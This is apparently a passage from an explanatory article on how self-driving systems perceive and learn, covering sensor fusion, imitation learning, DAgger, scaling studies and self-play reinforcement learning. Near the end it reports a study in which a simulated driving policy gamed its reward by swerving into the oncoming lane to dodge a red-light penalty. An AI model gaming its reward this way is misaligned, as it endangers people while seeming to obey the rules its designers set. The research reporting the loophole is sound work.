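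- The software can watch the raw sensor data. A burst of lidar echoes just in front of the car suggests fog, and a blur that stays in the same corner of the picture suggests dirt on the lens.
- It can compare sensors. If the radar tracks something moving where the camera sees an empty road, one of them is wrong.
- It can compare the network's internal description of the scene, the embeddings, with those from training, and raise an alarm when nothing similar turns up.
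- It can watch the detector's own confidence, which ought to fall when the picture gets harder.

A detector's confidence is the easiest of these signals to obtain, and Mahin and colleagues checked how far to trust it. They grouped boxes by confidence and compared each group's confidence with the share of its boxes that were correct. If a detector is 80 per cent sure of each of a hundred boxes, about eighty should be right. The average mismatch grew from 20 percentage points in clear weather to 28 in rain for one detector, and from 44 in clear weather to 58 at night for another.

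The detector in the table did much better, with a mismatch of about 2 points by day and slightly less at night. But this measure covers only the boxes that the detector drew, so it leaves out every pedestrian the detector missed. The detector found 55 per cent of pedestrians by day and 36 per cent at night, while its confidence became, if anything, more accurate. A car relying on confidence alone would have had no warning that the detector was missing more pedestrians.

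False alarms limit every such monitor. Suppose, with invented figures, that one minute of driving in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor catches 95 per cent of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In 100,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If the car pulled over each time, it would stop about every hour and a half, and about nine in ten stops would be unnecessary. Slowing down a little is much less disruptive and still shortens the braking distance usefully, but the car would not do so in the five unfamiliar minutes that the monitor missed.

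### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla stopped fitting radar to its new American Model 3 and Model Y cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that people drive with two eyes, so a car should be able to drive with cameras. A better argument is that every self-driving car needs excellent camera perception anyway, because it has to see traffic lights, signs, brake lamps and a police officer's gestures. A company that uses only cameras can also put the same cheap sensors in every car it sells and learn from all of them. Lidar was once far too expensive for that. Wang and colleagues put the price of a 64-beam unit at about $75,000 in 2020, though prices have since fallen a long way. Extra sensors also produce conflicting readings, and the software must then select which to use.

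Tesla can also point to some outside evidence. After it dropped radar, *Consumer Reports* and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety moved to withdraw their endorsements of the Model 3. Both restored them after further testing, but the endorsements are for a car with a person at the wheel.

Lidar and radar, which Waymo's cars carry, are useful alongside cameras because they fail for different reasons. A camera can miss a white lorry against a bright sky. The commentator Brad Templeton has pointed out that lidar will detect the lorry even if the software cannot identify it, and that this is enough to make the car stop. According to former employees, Tesla engineers warned Musk that without radar, cars could crash when something obscured the cameras. People drive by sight, but they also crash in fog and darkness, so their example is limited evidence that cameras are enough.

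Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, offer a direct comparison. They ran one detection system on nuScenes with the cameras alone, the lidar alone and both together. They then blurred patches of the pictures, using the shapes of real dirt on real lenses, or deleted 90 per cent of the lidar points at random. The average precision was:

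| Sensors used | Everything clean | Dirty cameras | 90% of lidar points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 35.6 | 20.9 | – |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | – | 34.1 |
| Cameras and lidar | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

With both sensors, dirt on the cameras barely lowered the system's score. Adding a lidar that had lost nine-tenths of its points still raised the score of clean cameras from 35.6 to 50.1. Dirty cameras with a clean lidar did slightly better than the lidar alone, so the disagreement between a good sensor and a bad one did no visible harm here. Newer systems may be more robust still. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports an average loss of under 7 points across a range of simulated faults, and under 3 for weather.

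These numbers overstate how well fused systems would do on the road, for two reasons. Deleting points at random leaves the remaining points accurate and evenly spread, but the fog in the tests by Ikeda and colleagues hid whole parts of a vehicle and added false echoes in front of it. Kumar and colleagues also degraded only one type of sensor at a time, while a downpour degrades the cameras and the lidar together. *SAMFusion* (2025) comes closer to real conditions, with nearly 13,000 recordings from Northern Europe at night and in fog and snow. It shows example scenes in which competing fused systems miss or misplace most objects after dark, while its own system does better. Developers choose such examples themselves, but the scenes do suggest that having several sensors doesn't guarantee reliable detection.

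The comparison also puts cameras at a disadvantage. The nuScenes score depends on placing each object accurately on the ground, which is what lidar does best, and the camera system in the test was trained on a small public dataset. Tesla trains on far more driving and uses 30 seconds of video at a time. There is good evidence that adding lidar makes a given system more accurate and better able to keep working with one bad sensor, but detection scores cannot establish whether a camera-only car can be safe enough.

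### Why an average score says little about safety

Average precision counts every object equally, however much it matters to safety. Suppose a test contains 1,000 objects. One detector misses 50 of them, all parked cars more than 80 metres away. Another misses 30, of which 25 are distant parked cars and five are children within 20 metres of the bumper. The second detector is more dangerous but scores higher, because it finds 97 per cent of the objects and the first finds only 95. The German detector in America had the opposite problem. It scored terribly for errors that would often have made no difference to the braking.

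The score is also calculated from each picture separately, so it doesn't show whether misses are scattered or consecutive. Two detectors might each process ten pictures a second and miss the pedestrian at the van in 5 per cent of them. The first detector's misses are independent. When the second misses her in one picture, it has a 90 per cent chance of missing her in the next, so it loses her for ten pictures on average.

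Missing her in the first eight pictures uses up nearly all of the 0.81 seconds that the car had to spare at 50 km/h. The chances are:

- independent misses: 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion
- misses that stick: 0.05 × 0.9⁷, or about one in 42

Both detectors have the same miss rate, and a test on single pictures would rank them as equals.

### Carrying perception errors into tests of the planner

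To find out which perception errors matter, engineers have to see how the car responds to them. They could simulate every laser pulse and camera picture and run the real perception software on the result, but that takes a lot of computing power. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed using a perception error model instead, which imitates the software's mistakes without simulating the sensors.

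To build a perception error model, engineers run the perception software on ordinary recordings and compare its output with boxes drawn by hand around the objects. They note which objects the software missed, how far off the positions were and how long each error lasted, then fit a statistical model to these errors. In a simulator, where the exact position of every object is available, the model removes some objects and shifts others, and the planner receives only this altered list. If the simulated car hits a pedestrian, the engineers can look up the error that caused it.

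In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) did this with Apollo, an open-source driving system, and used the method to compare camera, lidar and combined set-ups in simulated traffic. In their model, the chance of an error depends on where an object is, how much of it is hidden, and what errors came just before, so a missed object can stay missed. They concluded that the tests exposed limitations in the usual perception scores.

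Random perception errors rarely cause a crash, so a simulator can run for a long time before one happens. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, therefore trained a network to imitate the errors of modern detectors and searched its realistic errors for the most harmful ones. These raised the collision rate of a planner trained on human driving by up to 85 per cent. Because the errors were chosen for their harm, the figure does not predict how often such a planner would crash on the road. It does show that a planner that drives well with perfect information can depend heavily on that information being accurate.

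The quality of an error model depends on the recordings used to build it. If they contain no fog, the simulation will not include the errors that fog causes. The method also needs a list of detected objects to which it can add errors. A pure end-to-end model produces no such list, so its developers have to alter the input images instead and judge the result by how the car drives.

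## Experiments in learning to drive from human examples

Even a planner with a perfect list of the objects around it has to learn how to respond to them. Imitation learning can teach it this without trial and error. People drive while the car records its sensor data and their actions, and engineers then train a network to predict the driver's actions from the sensor data.

The simplest version is called behavioural cloning. The network receives a recorded moment of driving and outputs, for example, a steering angle. If the driver steered 3 degrees to the left and the network outputs 5, the training procedure adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference, then moves on to the next moment.

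### From ALVINN to today's networks

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a camera picture of 30 by 32 pixels and an even coarser laser image, and chose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes with known correct steering directions, rather than by having it copy a human driver, because photographing enough real roads in enough conditions was impractical. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre a second, slower than walking pace.

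In a follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau let the network learn from a person at the wheel. The person drove at about 4 miles an hour for five minutes while the network trained on the latest pictures. The network could then steer the van at up to 20 miles an hour along the same road, including parts it had never encountered. It had about 5,000 connections.

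Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, repeated the idea at the chip company NVIDIA. They trained a network of 250,000 adjustable numbers on about 72 hours of driving, without anyone labelling lane markings or kerbs. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered for about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. In their simulator, they assumed that each human takeover lasts six seconds. If takeovers on the road lasted as long, there was one about every five minutes.

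Both networks turned a single picture into a single steering command. Newer ones take in several seconds of data, often from many sensors, and output a path. Imitation is often only the first stage of their training. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, describe a competition entry that learns first from human driving and then by reinforcement learning in a simulator. It also filters out paths likely to cause a collision or leave the road.

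### How a small error grows

Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of getting back there. Suppose that a car is travelling at 50 km/h in a 3-metre lane and a slight steering error leaves it pointing one degree too far to the left:

1. After half a second, the car is 12 centimetres to the left of where it should be. Human drivers wander that much, so the network has probably trained on similar views and may steer back.
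2. If it does not, the car is 36 centimetres off after a second and a half. Few recordings start from there, and the network may simply steer straight ahead, as drivers do in most of its examples.
3. Before two seconds have passed, the widest passenger cars are over the lane line. The view now resembles almost nothing in the training data, and the next steering error may be much larger than the first.

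This is a distributional shift that the car causes itself. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad it can get. Suppose that a network makes a mistake with probability *ε* in the situations that a human driver gets into, and that a drive consists of *T* decisions. The expected number of mistakes can then be as high as:

*T*² × *ε*

For a network that makes ten decisions a second and is wrong once in 10,000, the numbers are:

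| Length of drive | Decisions | Mistakes if none leads to another (*Tε*) | Worst case (*T*²*ε*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 200 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 0.06 | 36 |

The worst case grows with the square of the drive's length because a longer drive has more chances for a first mistake and more time for its consequences. Over one minute, the chance of a first mistake is about 6 per cent. If the car never recovers, a mistake halfway through makes the remaining 300 decisions wrong, so the average is about 18 wrong decisions, half the number the formula allows for.

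Real driving is usually more forgiving than the worst case, because most small errors are easy to correct. For an hour's drive, the formula gives a worst case of 129,600 mistakes, which is more than the 36,000 decisions the car makes, so the formula is useless as a forecast. But it shows that a very low error rate on recordings does not guarantee a low error rate on the road.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

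Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. An expert drives, and the network trains on the recording.
2. The network drives, and sometimes gets into situations that the expert would have avoided.
3. The expert marks the correct action for each situation the network reached.
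4. Engineers add these examples to the earlier ones, retrain the network and return to step 2.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing video game whose track floats in space, so bad steering can send the kart over the edge. With ordinary imitation, training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and included few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training, and never after fifteen.

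They also proved that the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the drive if the expert can always recover quickly from the network's errors. Suppose the expert could get the car back on course within ten decisions, or one second, of any mistake. In the one-minute example, the expected number of mistakes is then roughly 10 × 600 × 1/10,000, or 0.6, instead of 36. This assumes that the network is still wrong only once in 10,000 decisions in the situations its own driving leads to. It also assumes that the expert can recover from the mistake, which is impossible if the network steers into a pedestrian.

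DAgger is awkward to use in a real car because the network has to make its mistakes on the road. The game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but in traffic a safety driver must take over before the car hits anything. The recording of his takeover shows how to recover from that point, but not what he would have done two seconds earlier. He could turn a disconnected steering wheel while the network drives, but he would not feel the car respond. Labelling the recordings afterwards is safer, but few people can tell from a video how many degrees they would have turned the wheel.

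The expert can also be a computer program. In a second test, on the game *Super Mario Bros.*, Ross and colleagues used a planning program that could calculate the exact consequences of each move. Some newer versions of DAgger use simulated traffic in a similar way. Waymo's corrections of its fleet's poor driving also resemble DAgger, because they start from situations the software itself got into.

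### Adding mistakes to the recordings

An easier method is to guess which errors the network will make and edit them into the human recordings. Pomerleau warned in 1989 that a network needs examples of recovery as well as accurate driving. In the follow-up, he made 14 extra copies of every camera picture, altered to look as though the van had been up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course, and changed the steering angle to bring the van back. Bojarski and colleagues did much the same, partly with real pictures from two extra cameras to the left and right. For the remaining positions, they stretched the pictures as though the ground were flat and everything above the horizon were infinitely far away, which distorted cars, trees and buildings.

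*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network trained at Waymo to imitate human drivers. The network received a map-like drawing of the street from above, with other road users as boxes, and output the car's path for the next two seconds. It trained on about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving, but imitation alone was not enough. For example, the car would get stuck behind a vehicle parked in a narrow street, or hit it, when there was room to pass.

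Bansal and colleagues therefore altered some of the recorded paths. They kept the start and end of a path, moved the middle by up to half a metre along and across the road, turned the car by up to 60 degrees and drew a smooth curve through the new point. This is easy in a drawing, because the software only has to move a box. Some altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, and the researchers deliberately left these in.

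The network should not copy a path that hits something, so they added a penalty for collisions. The software divides the drawing into small squares and calculates:

penalty = average over all squares of (probability that the car covers the square) × (1 if another road user is there, otherwise 0)

Human recordings contain no collisions, so a network that copies them well soon incurs almost no collision penalty and learns little from it. The altered paths keep the penalty useful throughout training. A similar penalty applies to leaving the road, and another to leaving the line of the recorded or altered path, regardless of the car's speed along it. Direct imitation trains the network to match the path's position, heading and speed at each moment. In the final version, the researchers switched it off for a random half of the examples, so the network learned from those only through the penalties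 and a few additional training tasks.

The researchers then let five versions drive in a simulator, with 20 variations of each situation:

| Training | Collisions with a parked car | Recovery after starting off-centre on a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | About half | Never |
| With altered paths | About half | At least half |
| With altered paths and penalties | About half | At least half |
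| The same, with imitation at half weight | About half | Always |
| The same, with direct imitation switched off in half the examples | 10% | Always |

The recovery test strongly favours the altered paths, because it starts the car in the kind of position that they add to the training data. The 10 per cent is two runs out of 20, not a crash rate, and in some variations the car approached too fast to get round the parked vehicle at all. The version with half-weight imitation did better than the final version behind a slow car, where the final version twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

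Bansal and colleagues also ran the final version in a real car and report that it behaved as it had in the simulator, but they don't give the mileage or the number of takeovers. They conceded that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planners. They thought it would need to explore in simulated traffic to learn merging and other situations that depend on how people react. An altered recording cannot show those reactions, because the other drivers in it do not respond to the changes.

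### Learning the wrong cue

A network can also learn to predict the human's actions from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera picture includes the dashboard, the network can predict most braking from the light, since a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a tenth of a second later. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light never brakes, even for a pedestrian.

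More recordings of the same kind do not help, because the brake light accompanies braking in all of them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses the brake light as its standard example. Danger on the road causes both the braking and the light, but the network cannot determine from the recordings whether the driver responded to the danger or to the light.

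De Haan and colleagues tested the effect from the brake-light thought experiment in simple video games. They printed a small number on the screen that showed the player's previous action. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, the network trained with the number predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than one trained without it, but scored lower when it played.

In an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, two networks of the same design learned to drive by copying an expert, but only one received the car's past positions. Those positions are useful, but they also reveal what the driver has just been doing. The network that received them had a 16 per cent lower prediction error on recordings. When the two networks drove, however, it covered only about half the distance and needed an average of 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3 for the other. It also averaged 6.5 collisions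 to the other's 3.4, though the collision counts varied so much that they are weak evidence on their own.

Pomerleau had had a similar problem with a real van. He trained a network on a dirt road with a ditch on the right, and it steered well in the direction it was trained on. On the way back, the van swerved from side to side. The edges of the road were hard to make out, so the network had relied on the ditch, which was now on the left.

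One remedy is to sometimes remove the misleading cue. Bansal and colleagues feared that their network would learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, so they deleted the car's past motion from half of the training examples. They ran 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign, and the network behaved correctly in all of them. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network that could work with any selection of its inputs, then looked for the right selection by asking an expert or by letting the network act. A network that drives a car would have to do this acting in a simulator.

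### Predicting a recording and driving a car

In an "open-loop" test, the network only predicts what the human driver did next, and the recording continues regardless. In a "closed-loop" test, the network's output moves the car, usually in a simulator. Only a closed-loop test can reveal compounding errors, because the network has to continue from wherever its earlier outputs put the car.

The two kinds of test can rank the same networks in opposite order. On 10,000 recorded examples, the imitation-only version of ChauffeurNet predicted the human's path more accurately than the final version, even though the final version drove far better. The final version's training included penalties and altered paths as well as imitation, so it put less emphasis on matching the human exactly.

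Researchers still debate how useful open-loop scores are. Many use NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a network's plan for the next four seconds of a recorded scene. *Lao Siji* (2026) argues that complicated new designs have brought such scores close to the human level, but that the scores only weakly reflect closed-loop driving.

### More data and more computing

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) is a Waymo study of whether imitation improves predictably with scale. It used 447,000 hours of manual driving by trained safety drivers, about 300 times as much driving as ChauffeurNet had. Someone who drove for an hour a day would need more than 1,200 years to match it.

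The researchers trained 84 networks, each with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable numbers. Each network received five seconds of history (the positions of road users, the road layout and the state of traffic lights) and predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. The study therefore tests planning and prediction, but not perception.

The prediction error fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing cut it by about the same percentage. If that cut were 20 per cent, to use an invented figure, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much computing. The curve flattened slightly towards the end, possibly because the networks were approaching the limit of what anyone can predict about traffic, because the data were too repetitive, or because the simplified input left out something useful.

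Baniodeh and colleagues also worked out how to divide a computing budget between network size and training examples. With ten times as much computing, the best network is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same budget, the best driving network is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which matters because the driving network has to run inside a car.

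In the driving tests, each network followed a given route through 30-second scenes in a simulator, making ten decisions a second. Some of the other road users replayed their recorded movements, and others reacted to the car. Failures fell with more computing, along a curve much like that for prediction error. Within this family of networks, better prediction went together with better driving.

That result does not contradict ChauffeurNet. Earlier studies that found little connection between prediction error and driving quality compared networks with different designs and training methods, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale. A company can therefore use prediction error to judge whether a larger version of its own network is likely to drive better, but not to compare that network with a competitor's.

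It is also unclear how much safer the larger networks were. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, but also if it got significantly further along the route than the human driver had, or significantly less far, for example because it waited too long at a junction. The study reports only the combined total for these failures, so the improvement could be mostly in matching the human's pace.

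### Recent end-to-end models

*Lao Siji* shows that imitation can leave gaps even in software that people already use. It starts from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose camera network was trained on a lot of real driving. The system kept to its lane and followed the car in front, but it could not turn at intersections. Before further training, it had 2.5 to 3.8 times as many sideways failures as collisions with whatever was ahead.

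The developers therefore let the network drive in a neural reconstruction, a three-dimensional scene that software builds from recorded drives. The reconstruction can show what the network's camera would see from places where the recording car never went, with less distortion than NVIDIA's stretched pictures of 2016. They corrected only the network's sideways path, and *Lao Siji* describes the result as competitive with other entries in the field. Neither longer training nor using recorded human paths as the target clearly improved the result. Practice in correcting its own errors seems to have helped this network more than additional copying, though the evidence comes from simulation.

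*DriveZero* (2026) replaces the human examples with those of another program. A "teacher" first learns by reinforcement learning, with exact information about every object, and a camera-based "student" then learns from the teacher. The developers claim that the student is the first end-to-end model to beat the human drivers' score on a standard NAVSIM test. The humans scored 94.8 and the teacher 95.8. These results do not show that either program drives more safely than a person, because the test scores only a few seconds of driving at a time, and fatal crashes are so rare that a set of short recorded scenes is unlikely to contain the events that lead to one.

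## Experiments in learning to drive by trial and error

Recordings of human driving contain few recoveries from mistakes, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own examples of recovery during training. Developers do most of this training in simulators, though one early experiment used a real car.

### A real car on a private road

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a Renault Twizy to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The Twizy is a two-seat electric car weighing 500 kg. It had one camera on the roof, a computer on board and a safety driver. Each attempt, or episode, went as follows:

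1. The safety driver placed the car in the middle of the lane and switched on the software.
2. The network received the camera picture, the speed and the steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed. The software added random noise to both.
3. The episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car went faster than 10 km/h.
4. The driver took the car back to the middle of the lane, which needed about 10 seconds, while the computer trained the network for about 25 seconds on what had happened so far.

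The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, so the total reward for an episode was the distance the car travelled before the safety driver intervened. One part of the network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow an action. Another part, the actor, chooses the action and is trained to favour those with high estimated reward.

Later rewards count for less, by a factor of 0.9 for each step. If the car earns one point a step until the driver takes over after *n* steps, the episode is worth:

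1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

An action's value is 4.1 points if the driver takes over after 5 steps, 8.8 after 20 and 10 if the driver never intervenes. Steering towards the verge gets a low value because the driver soon takes over, although nobody has labelled the lane for the network.

The noise made the car try different actions. At each step, the software kept part of the previous noise and added a fresh random amount, so the car drifted for a moment instead of twitching. Kendall and colleagues had to balance small noise that soon returns to zero, which is easier for the safety driver to anticipate, against larger swings, which take the car into more varied situations.

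They report the best result for each policy:

| Policy | Training | Distance per takeover | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 7.35 m | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 22.7 m | 11 |
| Learned from full pictures | 35 episodes, 298.8 m, 37 minutes | 143.2 m | 1 |
| Learned from compressed pictures | 11 episodes, 195.5 m, 15 minutes | – | 0 |

In the last version, a second network reduced each picture to a short list of numbers, which left the policy less to learn. The total distance the car drove in its 11 training episodes was shorter than the road it then drove without help. But these are best results on a single road, so they don't show how often the method would fail.

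The experiment was tolerable for several reasons. At 10 km/h the Twizy has about 1,900 joules of kinetic energy, roughly a hundredth of what a 2,000 kg car has at 30 miles an hour. If the driver takes 0.65 seconds to react, the car travels only 1.8 metres in that time. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the safety driver could cancel the episode and restore the network to its earlier state. The researchers had also found suitable training settings in a simulator, so they did not have to search for them with the car.

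The reward gives the network less to learn from as its driving improves. An average training episode was 18 metres long, so at first the network had a takeover to learn from every few seconds of driving. A much better car that travelled at 50 km/h and needed one takeover every 50,000 km would have to drive for 11,000 hours to have eleven takeovers. Each takeover would also show only that something had gone wrong, not which earlier decision was the mistake.

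Kendall and colleagues point out that the reward also ignores the car's destination, and that a policy rewarded for distance may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain, which means crossing oncoming traffic.

### Blocking dangerous actions before the car tries them

A low speed limit protects people by keeping mistakes mild. At a junction, where the car must cross faster traffic, engineers can instead remove dangerous actions from the policy's choices. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) tried this at Honda's American research institute. The task was to turn left from a standstill at a junction with no signs.

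Every 0.2 seconds, the policy could wait or set off at one of three accelerations. Before each choice, a program predicted where every other car would be if it kept its speed, and drew a region around each predicted position. The regions started with an uncertainty of 2 metres and grew as the program predicted further ahead. The program did the same for the self-driving car at each acceleration, and blocked any choice that made the car's region overlap with another car's. The policy could explore freely among the remaining choices, and it could always wait.

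Isele and colleagues trained each network on 20,000 simulated turns. For a completed turn, one network earned 0.1 × (*d* − 10) points, where *d* was the car's smallest distance in metres from another car. Passing at 30 metres earned 2 points, and passing at 4 metres lost 0.6. Early in training, many turns came within 10 metres of another car, but after about 7,000 trials that cluster of close passes had disappeared. They recorded no collisions during training. However, the car ran out of time more often, because the safest way to avoid other cars is not to turn.

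The learned policy performed much better than a simple rule with a wider fixed margin, so the network did learn something from exploring among the permitted actions. A second network, which lost points whenever it made other cars brake, learned to pull out close behind a passing car.

The safety guarantee is much weaker than the clean record suggests. The regions were meant to cover six standard deviations of prediction error. For almost any distribution of errors, the chance that another car leaves its region is at most 1 in 36. Isele and colleagues halve this to 1.4 per cent, because a car that strays away from the self-driving car does no harm. If the errors were normally distributed, the chance would be about one in a billion. Nobody knows how close the chance is to that figure for real drivers, particularly those who suddenly accelerate to close a gap.

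All the exploration took place in the simulator. The researchers used a real car at a junction in Mountain View, California, only to check the finished policy. The experiment therefore demonstrates a safer way to explore, but it does not show a car exploring safely in real traffic.

### Self-play in simulated traffic

A simulator has to supply other road users for the policy to practise with. In self-play, copies of the same policy control them. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* describes simulated cars that initially act at random and crash frequently. As the policy improves, it has to deal with more competent drivers.

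The largest published demonstration used Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) placed up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on a simulated map and gave each a destination. One network of six million adjustable numbers controlled them all. It received the positions and speeds of nearby road users, but not their destinations.

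Each road user earned rewards for reaching its goals and driving centred in its lane, and lost points for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. The simulator varied the weights of these rewards at random, so some cars drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Each car received only its own weights as input, so the policy had to learn to drive among others without data on how they were likely to behave.

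The amount of practice was enormous:

- 38,400 simulated worlds ran at the same time on one computer with eight graphics processors.
- The eight maps had 136 km of road between them, which the simulator stretched, skewed and mirrored to add variety.
- Each hour of computing produced 7.2 million km of driving.
- A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days.
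- At less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000.

The total is about six times the distance that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of 2025. The simulated cars needed much of that distance to learn. In one test, a blockage forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After roughly 3 million km of training, cars in the furthest lane managed the merge only some of the time, and they became reliable after about 90 million km. The long distance also helps with the thinning reward, because even rare mistakes still occur often. The training program discarded up to 80 per cent of the experience as too ordinary to learn from and concentrated on the rest.

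The finished policy beat specialised programs on three public benchmarks, although it had not learned from any human driving. On Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. The researchers attribute only five of these to their policy. In most of the others, the scene began with a collision already under way or the benchmark's simulated cars made one unavoidable. The researchers classified the collisions themselves, but they published videos of the cases.

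In a longer test, the policy averaged 17.5 years and more than 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an American average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of human drivers in San Francisco. These figures do not show that the policy is safer than people, because the test took place in Gigaflow itself, among copies of the same policy. The researchers had also reduced the random disturbances, made decisions more frequent and set every road user to put safety first. A car in San Francisco shares the street with people who have different habits and are sometimes drunk or looking at a phone.

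Most of self-play's famous successes are in games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Drivers in traffic must cooperate, and a policy trained by self-play can learn conventions that only its copies follow. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained purely for reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

It is also unclear how much self-play contributes. *DriveZero* compared a policy trained to control a single car with policies trained to also control up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. The self-play policies received twice as many training updates but on average performed about as well as the single-car policy.

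### A loophole at the red light

An attempt to build on Gigaflow produced much lower scores. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia trained policies on a detailed map of their own city, where they eventually want to run a real car. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* also proposes self-play on a map of the target city, so a company would not need recordings of people driving there.

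Of Tartu's two policies, the one that was better at completing routes scored between 17 and 29 on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, where Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. On Waymax, the Tartu policy collided in 2.2 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.43 per cent for Gigaflow. Tartu did not repeat the Gigaflow experiment exactly. Its policy had a tenth as many adjustable numbers and trained on 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500. It had also never trained on CARLA's maps, while Gigaflow had trained on altered versions of them. The result shows that the general method does not guarantee good driving, but it does not refute Gigaflow.

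The policy collided with other vehicles about as rarely in CARLA as in Gigaflow. It lost many points for running red lights, so the researchers watched 110 of these violations. They estimate that in about 84 per cent of them, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red but had not yet fully entered the junction, which CARLA counts as an offence.

The other 16 per cent were reward hacking. The training simulator represented a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction. Crossing the line on red cost up to one point, as much as the car earned by reaching four waypoints. But the line did not extend across the oncoming lane. The policy learned to move into that lane, drive past the end of the line and continue through the junction without the penalty:

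| Action at a red light | Penalty for crossing the line | Danger in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | None | Low |
| Drive over the line | Up to 1 point | High |
| Drive round it in the oncoming lane | None | Higher still |

Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. This would close the loophole they found, but not others that nobody has noticed. They believe Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way, yet it rarely ran red lights, and they do not explain the difference.

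The policy also ignored some rules for which it had no reward. In 63 tests at junctions and roundabouts, one car approached on the main road and another from a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but in 59 per cent of the tests the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line from the policy changed only one result. This suggests that the cars avoided each other without using the traffic rule, which works only if the other driver is equally flexible.

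At pedestrian crossings, the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39 per cent of 64 tests. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14 per cent, drove across behind her in 71 per cent and drove across in front of her in 15 per cent. Driving close behind a pedestrian may avoid a collision in a simulator where she follows a fixed path, but a real person may hesitate or step back.

Some rules are hard to turn into a reward. The Tartu researchers have not found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way properly, and they propose learning such behaviour from people. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explores combining self-play with human data. The policy can learn from recordings of human driving what drivers expect of each other, while self-play gives it practice in situations that the recordings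 lack.

### From simulated boxes to camera pictures

Gigaflow's policy receives a list of exact positions and speeds, which no sensor provides. According to *Pictura* (2026), the simulators fast enough for self-play produce no camera images, and those that produce realistic images are far too slow.

One solution is to use very simple pictures. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, built a simulator that draws vehicles and people as boxes, lane lines as flat strips and traffic lights as small balls. They trained an end-to-end model in three steps:

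1. A small "teacher" policy learned by self-play from exact positions, as in Gigaflow.
2. A larger "student" drove all the vehicles in the simulator using only the simple pictures. As in DAgger, the teacher supplied the correct path for every situation the student reached.
3. The researchers matched real camera pictures with simple drawings of the same scenes. They then retrained only the part of the student that processes pictures, so that a real street produced nearly the same internal description as its drawing.

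The second step greatly reduced the practice needed. In a comparison with a smaller network, reinforcement learning directly from the pictures took about 3,000 times as many steps to reach the same score.

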